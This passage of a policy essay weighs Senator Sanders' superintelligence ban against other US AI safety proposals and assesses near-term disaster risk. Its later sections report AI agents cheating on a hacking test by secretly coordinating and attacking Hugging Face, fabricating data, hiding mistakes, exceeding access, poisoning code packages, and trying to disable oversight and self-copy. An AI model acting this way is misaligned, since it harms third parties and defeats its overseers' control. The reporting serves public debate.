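2. It is irresponsible for society to let anyone go on advancing a dangerous technology that they are losing control of.
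3. Congress should therefore pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

The statements Sanders quotes in support of the first premise are milder than the premise. In January Amodei called AI systems "unpredictable and difficult to control". In July more than 1,000 scientists at AI companies warned of "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years. OpenAI's statement comes closest to the premise because it concerns what agents can do now. The company said they can get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

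These quotations show that the companies cannot *fully* control their most capable systems. Sanders used the word "fully" in the essay but dropped it in his October post. The difference affects his whole argument, because nobody fully controls cars or new medicines either, and few people think developing them is irresponsible. The quotations support his premise if it means only that control is incomplete, but incomplete control doesn't show that all further development is irresponsible. Further development would obviously be irresponsible if the companies could no longer reliably stop their own systems, but the quotations don't establish that.

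Later evidence gives some support to his stronger claim. The employees who spoke to Axios in November said some unreleased models were impossible to contain even in internal tests. That month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Wang's remark supports a ban on superintelligence better than a pause on today's development, because it is about systems that don't exist yet.

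Sanders says he is not an expert, so he relies heavily on testimony. Chief executives who call their products hard to control may have a commercial motive, because talk of immense power can attract investors. That weakens their testimony, even though they seem to be admitting something against their own interest, which courts and historians usually give extra weight. Two employees who endorsed the bill are more convincing, because neither had an obvious commercial reason to do so. Cappelletti reported that they were Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who both gave their names. Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Two endorsements are little evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

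Sanders also complained that none of the AI companies had taken meaningful steps to honour their own safety promises. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta's pledge to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems went beyond what they could operate safely. It also quotes a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause scaling "and/or delay the deployment" of new models if its safeguards fell behind. But each promise is conditional, and each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met. The "and/or" also lets Anthropic keep training a model as long as it delays the release. These loopholes weaken his charge that the companies broke their word, but they support his remedy, because a promise gives the public little protection if only the company that made it can enforce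 it.

Some executives had also said that they would slow down if others did. When Sanders proposed the data centre moratorium, he cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Stanciuc thought that the reasoning of the employees' July petition weakened Sanders' case, because the signatories believed that no company could risk slowing down alone. That reasoning does weaken his August letter, which asked three companies to stop voluntarily, but it supports the bill, at least within the United States, because a statute would stop all the American companies at once.

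The second premise, about responsibility, appeals to how society treats other products. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". In December Sanders said that the authorities would investigate a toy maker whose product injured children and shut a restaurant that made its customers ill. These comparisons show that AI is not regulated like ordinary products, but in both of Sanders' examples the authorities act against one business after it has hurt someone. He wants to stop a whole class of products before the disaster he fears. Medicines are a closer parallel, since a manufacturer must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. That model fits the approvals that would follow the pause much better than it fits a permanent ban.

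The step to the conclusion needs a further premise, which Sanders has never spelled out, that a pause would prevent more harm than it caused. Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe is p without a pause and q with one, that the catastrophe would do harm H, and that the pause would cost C, including the benefits people would have to wait for. A pause is then worth having if

(p − q) × H > C

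Nearly all of Sanders' evidence concerns p, the chance of catastrophe without a pause. The inequality depends on p − q, the amount by which a pause would reduce that chance. If the chance were 5% without a pause and 4% with one, the relevant figure would be one percentage point. If a pause let more reckless developers take the lead, q could be higher than p.

Sanders answered in December that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but "I would rather be safe than sorry". This reasoning has force if the feared catastrophe is the end of humanity. With eight billion lives at stake, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, and very few drawbacks of a pause would outweigh that. But the argument also requires some reason to believe that a pause would reduce the risk by that much, which fear of the catastrophe cannot supply.

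The inequality also helps to distinguish Sanders' two proposals. A pause that ends when a regulator is ready delays the benefits of AI, while a permanent ban on superintelligence gives up some of them for good unless Congress lifts it. On the day of the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and that the country certainly needed an AI agency. But he called a permanent and unilateral ban too broad, and he thought it neglected the harm AI already does. He preferred Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let companies build more capable systems once they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had adequate control.

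Aguirre's wording fits Sanders' premises better than the bill does. If further development is irresponsible because companies lack control, then a company that proved it had control should be free to continue. Aguirre's rule would still keep a system illegal if such proof were impossible, as Sanders could argue it may always be for a system smarter than its examiners. The permanent ban would then add only protection against an agency that accepted inadequate proof.

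### Would the bill outlaw AI that already exists?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November that the bill would criminalise existing systems. Schlangen cited the sponsors' own statement, made when they introduced the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits.

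The wording of the bill largely supports Schlangen. A trait that "could lead to" superintelligence need not be likely to do so, and the ban on possession covers models that a company has already built. Evidence about current models also supports Schlangen, since a prosecutor could reasonably call their effect on AI development great acceleration. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

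A defender of the bill might start with Arvind Narayanan's distinction between automating tasks and automating the process they belong to. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, argues that people still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify. In his reading of Anthropic's figures, the highest level of automation was still at 0%. Since the bill refers to the capacity to automate "the process" of AI research, a court could decide that no current model has it. But today's models could still be covered by the words "greatly accelerate" or by the bill's language on hacking and deception.

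The breadth of the list creates a problem that the sponsors may not have intended. They present the bill as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on all other frontier systems. But if the leading models already have one of the six precursor traits, they would remain illegal after the pause ended. The new department could then charter only advanced systems with none of those traits, and it is doubtful whether any frontier company makes one. Roll Call and Reason both report an outright ban on systems with such traits, although Stan treated self-modification as a warning sign, which would be a much milder rule.

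Schlangen also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly disregarding a serious and unjustified risk, so an engineer who had no idea that a model could automate research would probably be safe, but an executive who had read the company's test results would not be. This standard would be ordinary if the prohibited traits were precisely defined, but it is harsh when they are defined this loosely.

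Sanders' best reply would be to admit that the bill is broad and amend it. He believes that current frontier models are dangerous, so he can defend a bill that covers them. The law also already restricts explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone has misused them, which answers Schlangen's suggestion that it is strange to ban something for what it could do. But citizens and companies should be able to tell what a criminal law forbids. The sponsors could require that a trait be likely to lead to superintelligence, set a measurable threshold for each trait, and let the department license systems that fall below it. They already want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which would make little sense if every system with such an ability had to be eliminated.

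### Allies and narrower proposals

On 16 September, the date set for Sanders' briefing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also proposed a pause. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, shares Sanders' alarm and credited the bill's sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory pause in the US without an international agreement.

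Casar has since given priority to a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In early November, a day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI". He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" to do so would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Such a ban would leave most uses of AI alone and target the process that Amodei wants to limit and that Wang finds hard to imagine controlling. Narayanan, who is far less alarmed than Sanders, considers self-improvement without people in the loop a more tractable target for regulation than computing thresholds or superintelligence.

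The narrow version still needs a definition of "recursive self-improvement." When asked on the podcast how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, which uses the term once and does not define it. AI already helps to build better AI at every leading company, so a ban would have to specify when that help becomes self-improvement. One possible test is whether people still choose the experiments and approve each new model. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* announced a proposal by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, to monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. Monitoring is far from a ban, but it would produce measurements that a ban could use.

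Sanders' most surprising ally is Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster and former Trump strategist. In September, Barrett (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that both men thought unchecked AI was dangerous and Washington was too slow to restrain it. Both had already opposed data centres. Bannon's support could make it easier for Republicans to vote for restrictions that Trump opposes, but Bannon has no vote in Congress, and his agreement that AI should be restrained doesn't mean he would support a new federal department and 20-year sentences.

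On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the warnings of company leaders, as Sanders does. A court could in principle order a halt without Congress, but the plaintiffs have to show that the companies are breaking an existing law, while Sanders has to persuade legislators to write a new one. Under California's main statute on unfair competition, private plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to do when the case concerns a catastrophe that has not happened.

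## The alternatives to a pause

Many people who reject Sanders' pause still accept that AI could do serious harm. They disagree about who should prevent it and how much the law should require of AI companies before a disaster.

### Self-regulation

On 29 September, ten days before the Axios report, Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with them. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the other signatories were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Their companies promised to put "robust internal controls" on their models, have an independent auditor check that the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

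Trump told reporters afterwards, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." The "tremendous self-regulation" that Raw Story quoted is probably a version of this remark, though he may have used both words. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing them. The accord's text leaves room to turn them into law later, and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

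American law already requires something similar for company accounts. A publicly traded company needs internal controls over its bookkeeping, an outside auditor and an audit committee on its board. Unlike the AI accord, the law also has a federal body inspect the auditors and allows prison sentences for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

Trump has given several reasons for going no further. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower progress, he told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to stay ahead of China. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that he also blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". CBS News, in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), quoted him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART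 PRESIDENT". At the White House, he argued that the models are so complex that outsiders can hardly get into them, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA will catch people who misuse them. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological advances had already made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete.

Johnson has a point, because Congress could easily spend a year on a law about models that nobody uses by the time it passes. Trump's practical arguments are weaker. If outsiders can't examine a model, the accord's auditors can't either. And the FBI can arrest someone who robs a bank with the help of AI, but no person directed the attack on Hugging Face.

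The administration had put its opposition to regulation in writing in June. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credited America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Yet in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a pattern of such case-by-case interventions, with no clear rules for companies to follow in advance.

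On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named for his preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, leads it. The group is to coordinate federal work on keeping America in the lead and protecting the public (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). None of the announced tasks involves inspecting a model or stopping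 its release.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is the member who could do most to give the accord some force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes him as leading the group with Clayton. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could try to treat broken safety promises the same way, without waiting for Congress.

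The main argument for self-regulation is that a company understands its own models better than any agency does and can act on a problem at once. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without needing a new law. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord leaves room for innovation, including in safety.

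His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents, which happened while the companies were regulating themselves. Duball cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, quoted David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI's safety team and wrote that the company sprints "from one launch to the next" without enough care. Self-regulation depends on employees like Robinson being able to slow a launch, and he evidently thought he could not.

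### Laws passed before a disaster

Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, thinks the export-control episode shows the need for legislation. In an opinion article, he wrote that the government shouldn't be inventing procedures during an emergency. He said Washington had improvised with a trade tool that was never meant for AI emergencies, and had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

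On 23 July Representative Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut them down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The government would match its response to the severity of the incident. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records that investigators need. Unlike Sanders' bill, this one would let a company keep training stronger models as long as it could turn them off.

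Hashim and Irwin reported in early October that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue". That doesn't necessarily mean he supports the Lieu–Moran text. Democratic representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs have described their own bill, with an "emergency switch" and a federal agency to set standards.

Curi wrote that experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems, but she did not name them or give their reasons. One obvious reason is that no switch would work on downloaded copies of open-weight models. A maker's switch might also fail to stop a closed model. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, said that in controlled tests advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Shutting down a widely used model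 would cut off every business that relies on it, perhaps including those using it to defend their networks.

Supporters answer that the bill is aimed only at the largest developers' most powerful systems. Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced closed-weight models are the ones already making unauthorised attacks on other companies. Steinhauser, who had wanted a more measured approach than Sanders', pointed out that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared the switch to brakes, which let a car go faster.

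The answer is convincing for a closed model that has not copied itself elsewhere, if somebody notices the problem in time. Some supporters say the shutdown power applies to "deployed" systems, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to that attack, so its final text would have to cover models that a company has not yet released.

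The FRONTIER Act would apply earlier, while companies develop and test their models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. According to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), it would require risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports, continuing assessments and model cards, which describe what a model can do and how its maker tested it. The duties would depend on the developer's size. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said that only a handful of companies with very large research budgets would be covered. The office's summary includes no power to stop a model in an emergency, so the act would not replace a kill switch.

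The dispute is over whether the act should override state laws, which is called preemption. It would do so on transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, setting a single national standard instead. Its sponsors argue that a company should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Many Democrats, including Beyer and Jacobs, object because weak federal rules could displace stronger state ones. LawAI, an AI law research institute, judged that Congress should not pass the broader draft that the act grew out of, but that a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The policy analyst Adam Thierer said that no national law will pass without preemption. A deal therefore probably depends on how strict the federal rules would be in exchange for preemption.

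The proposal from John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, is harder to assess because its text is not public. On 30 July Klobuchar promised to advance it "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). By September Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had joined the talks, and people told Semafor that this was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft. Cruz said that it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". If it covers only those, it would not address the event that the companies reportedly expect most, a cyberattack on essential services.

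Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published a framework in October for "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts. Trahan proposed a separate bill on legal liability. An older bill by Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal would require government testing of powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

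None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Guthrie had backed at least the central idea of the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act was pending in his committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and he endorsed parts of it in October. The Thune–Klobuchar proposal was still far from a deal on 9 October. Hashim and Irwin predicted that day that Congress would pass nothing on their list in 2026, though some Democrats feared that Republicans would try to pass a bill before the new Congress in January. Any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse, along with Sanders'.

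### Resilience

All these proposals try to change how companies build or run AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put more of the effort into helping society live with it. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform the world, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the inertia of large organisations.

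Kapoor and his colleagues say that many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics assume the same because they treat slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. Others see the obstacles but want to keep existing institutions exactly as they are. The "missing quadrant" is for those who answer yes to both questions.

They argue against relying on a slowdown because they expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, aligning models and keeping them from people who would misuse them can be only part of the defence. In their view, resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, is the most neglected part and should become central. For the disaster in the companies' scenarios, that might mean a water plant that staff can run by hand, or a bank that can restore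 its records from offline copies.

Kapoor and his colleagues also want to reform institutions. AI may speed up the discovery of new medicines, but clinical trials would still take years, so they would ask how regulators could test drugs faster and still safely. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained within its control.

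The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replied that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that governance and alignment research are urgently needed. Her remark about motives doesn't refute the essay, but her point about urgency is harder to answer, because institutions usually take years to reform and Curi's insiders expected a major event within a year. The obstacles also slow defenders more than attackers. A hospital needs a budget, approval and trained staff before it can use AI to protect its network, while a criminal or an escaped agent needs none of these.

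Kapoor and his colleagues could answer that this is why the work should start now. Backups and manual controls help no matter what caused the failure, including attacks with open-weight models that an American pause would not cover. But while they would help in a blackout, they offer little protection against the outcome Sanders fears most, a superintelligence that people can't control and that could end humanity.

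### The claim that talk of catastrophe is hype

Another group of critics thinks that the debate about catastrophe serves the companies. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, traces the problem to the term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the term was marketing from the beginning and that it lumps together unrelated technologies, from chess programs to systems that predict the shapes of proteins. She wrote that when scientists speak of thinking machines, they draw on what their audience knows from science fiction.

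She had applied this to the pause debate in 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month halt. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors responded that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and neglected actual harms, including exploited workers, data taken without permission and power concentrated in a few companies. They wanted transparency and accountability rules for companies that build AI systems. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, made a related complaint in *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026). He called the reliance on science-fiction disasters the "Skynet fallacy", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and argued that such scenarios express fear but don't point to realistic changes in policy.

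Trump and his allies also accuse the industry of exaggeration. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that they dismissed calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. Bender wants companies to answer for more and Trump wants fewer rules, so Congress cannot choose a policy just by accepting that the industry exaggerates.

Suspicion about motives is reasonable. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warned that business revenue and national security drive some factions in this debate, and that lawmakers who miss these motives may miss the real consequences. But a sales motive does not explain the warnings of Coxon and Robinson, who gave up their jobs. Butterick himself accepts that AI could plausibly break out of its container, because this is "already happening". *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argued that much of the left has persuaded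 itself to hate, mock and ignore AI, and has therefore ceded to the right the debate about a serious threat.

Incident reports and liability for damage could address both present and future harms, helping someone whom a chatbot has harmed as well as a city that has lost electricity. Sanders' bill is more open to the objection that it makes people choose between the two, as Marcus pointed out.

### The proposals compared

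The last column lists the main thing that each proposal would leave for somebody to settle after a disaster.

| Proposal | Before a disaster | Left for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment (White House and companies) | Companies adopt controls and hire auditors voluntarily | Binding rules and penalties |
| Super Intelligence Force | Officials coordinate policy and consult the public and industry | Any power over models |
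| Company pacing plans | Companies admit evaluators and, if rivals agree, limit speed or capability | Legal enforcement |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Developers keep a means of shutdown | The shutdown order, and open-weight copies |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Large developers face audits and report incidents | Emergency powers |
| Thune–Klobuchar proposal, with Cruz | Guardrails, apparently for biological and nuclear risks | Probably cyberattacks |
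| Beyer–Jacobs proposal | An agency sets standards and the government gets an emergency switch | The decision to use the switch |
| Cantwell framework | Government and independent experts oversee frontier models | Details that a bill would need |
| Trahan's liability bill | The threat of lawsuits encourages care | Compensation, through the courts |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government tests powerful models before release | Misuse that the tests missed |
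| Whitesides–Harrigan bill | Government monitors AI's ability to do AI research | Any limit on that ability |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | A ban on recursive self-improvement | Misuse of existing models |
| Warren's proposal | A pause in AI development | Harm from existing models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A pause, a permanent ban and a new department | Harm from copies already downloaded |
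| Resilience (Kapoor and colleagues) | Stronger defences and reformed institutions | Recovery, and who should pay for the damage |

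## How likely a large AI-caused disaster is in the near term

Many people in the AI industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, which puts the deadline between April and October 2027 if counted from 9 October 2026. Curi wrote that the companies anticipate an event that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, power or water, but she didn't specify a minimum number of people or duration. The forecast could reasonably be counted as correct if at least a city's worth of people lose one of these services for several hours or more, and this probably would not have happened without AI.

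Outages of that size already happen without advanced AI. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, with no attacker involved, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals in many countries. If another such outage happens in 2027, people may therefore argue more about whether AI caused it than about its size. The outages Sanders mentioned in December already raise that question, because nobody has shown that AI played a part in them.

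AI could cause such an event through loss of control or misuse. A company can make loss of control less likely by containing its own agents. Misuse depends on criminals and governments anywhere in the world, including those who run open-weight models.

### Loss of control in 2026

The most serious known case took place in July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult hacking test. Each was meant to work alone, but according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact through a secret message board, where they shared over 70,000 messages and files and formed a sprawling hierarchy. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) explained in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the agents were trying to cheat. They inferred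 that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and what they took helped them score higher.

Nobody lost access to a bank or to running water, and Booth judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. The harm was limited in large part because the agents were after test answers, and shutting down a public service would not have helped them get any. A similar group inside the network of a hospital or a grid operator could do far more damage, even by accident. We therefore can't infer much from the incident about how often runaway agents would cause a disaster, though it is useful evidence of how long a company can fail to notice them.

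OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reported that one internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May and that another found related evidence on 27 June. On 5 July the board broke down, which set off a security incident. The attack followed on 11 July, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening. A company this slow to recognise an attack by its own agents would probably not stop one on a water utility before the damage was done.

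Outsiders still don't know the full extent of what happened. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and gave them six days. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards. They had so much material that they relied on one of OpenAI's own models to analyse it. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier documented cases of misalignment, the term for AI acting in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

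Franzen described another case, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had turned a largely dormant German programmers' wiki into a place to trade answers, leaving about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that OpenAI agents had used in a similar way. They also linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby. The Chinese technology writers 字母榜 (2026), in *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* ("How frightening is the botnet Amodei describes?"), noted that RubyGems had not confirmed this attribution.

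If the attribution is right, the RubyGems case is in one respect more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike a wiki full of test answers, a malicious package can spread to businesses that the agents never attacked directly, because many companies build their products from shared packages.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents, which listed 19 by 16 October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that most had occurred in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the six cases OpenAI published on 16 September all arose during training or evaluation. They included attempts to conceal mistakes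 and fabricate data.

OpenAI marked two of the four newest cases as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Its written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical, but the agent continued. In the other, a model looking up public data went on to change live internal systems. In a less serious case, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given.

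*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. OpenAI did not tell Forlini which government's website had held the hospital data, so it is unclear whether the two reports describe the same event.

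All of these cases fall far short of a city losing its banks or its power. The change to live systems is the most relevant to the forecast, because an agent that can alter a running system can also break it. The list is a minimum, since it covers only what one company has found. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it was still notifying others whom its models had affected in less significant ways. According to Booth, Anthropic disclosed in April that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when a researcher received an email from the model.

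OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and it monitors them more widely. If these measures hold, a repeat is less likely, because most of the known cases arose during training or evaluation with live internet access. However, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said in November that they could not contain certain unreleased models even in internal tests, so the same precautions may work less well on models in 2027 than they did in 2026.

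### Misuse in 2026

A hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that at least five lenders were affected. CrowdStrike found files the attacker had left exposed online, which showed that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool in which AI agents probe a network for weak points. Security teams normally use such tools to test their own defences.

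ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but Claude Code can run other companies' models, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's own model helped. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reported that some of the sessions used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and that the model used in the others was unknown.

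The attacker took the personal data of tens of thousands of customers. Bot Mutiny, citing the security news site BleepingComputer, added that some of the attacks caused system outages. That brings the case closer to the threshold of people losing access to banking than data theft alone would, but how close is unclear without knowing how long the outages lasted or how many customers they affected.

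Curi thought the campaign showed how much damage one person can do, but police were still examining whether an individual or an organised group was responsible. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that CrowdStrike suspected a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China, but could not confirm the link. The attacker seems to have had no specific plan for making money and asked an AI tool where to sell the data. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI let someone with little preparation breach several large banks.

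AI was not enough by itself. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that poor defences had let the attacker in. Lee reported that South Korean authorities were considering relaxing the rules that make banks keep their internal networks separate, so that banks could use AI for defence. This could help banks spot an intruder sooner, but it would also weaken one of the barriers to getting in.

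The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October involved much more money. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that hijacking the tool was the only new step and that the thieves needed no AI for the others. If he is right, AI was mainly a weak point in Binance's defences.

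Whether the Binance theft counts as a large AI-caused disaster depends on the threshold. New laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report an incident only if it risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Binance lost more than six times that amount. But the theft hit a single exchange and did not cut a city off from its banks, and AI played only a small part, so an insider who cited it in 2027 as the predicted event would be reading the forecast too loosely.

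### Weaknesses that AI has exposed

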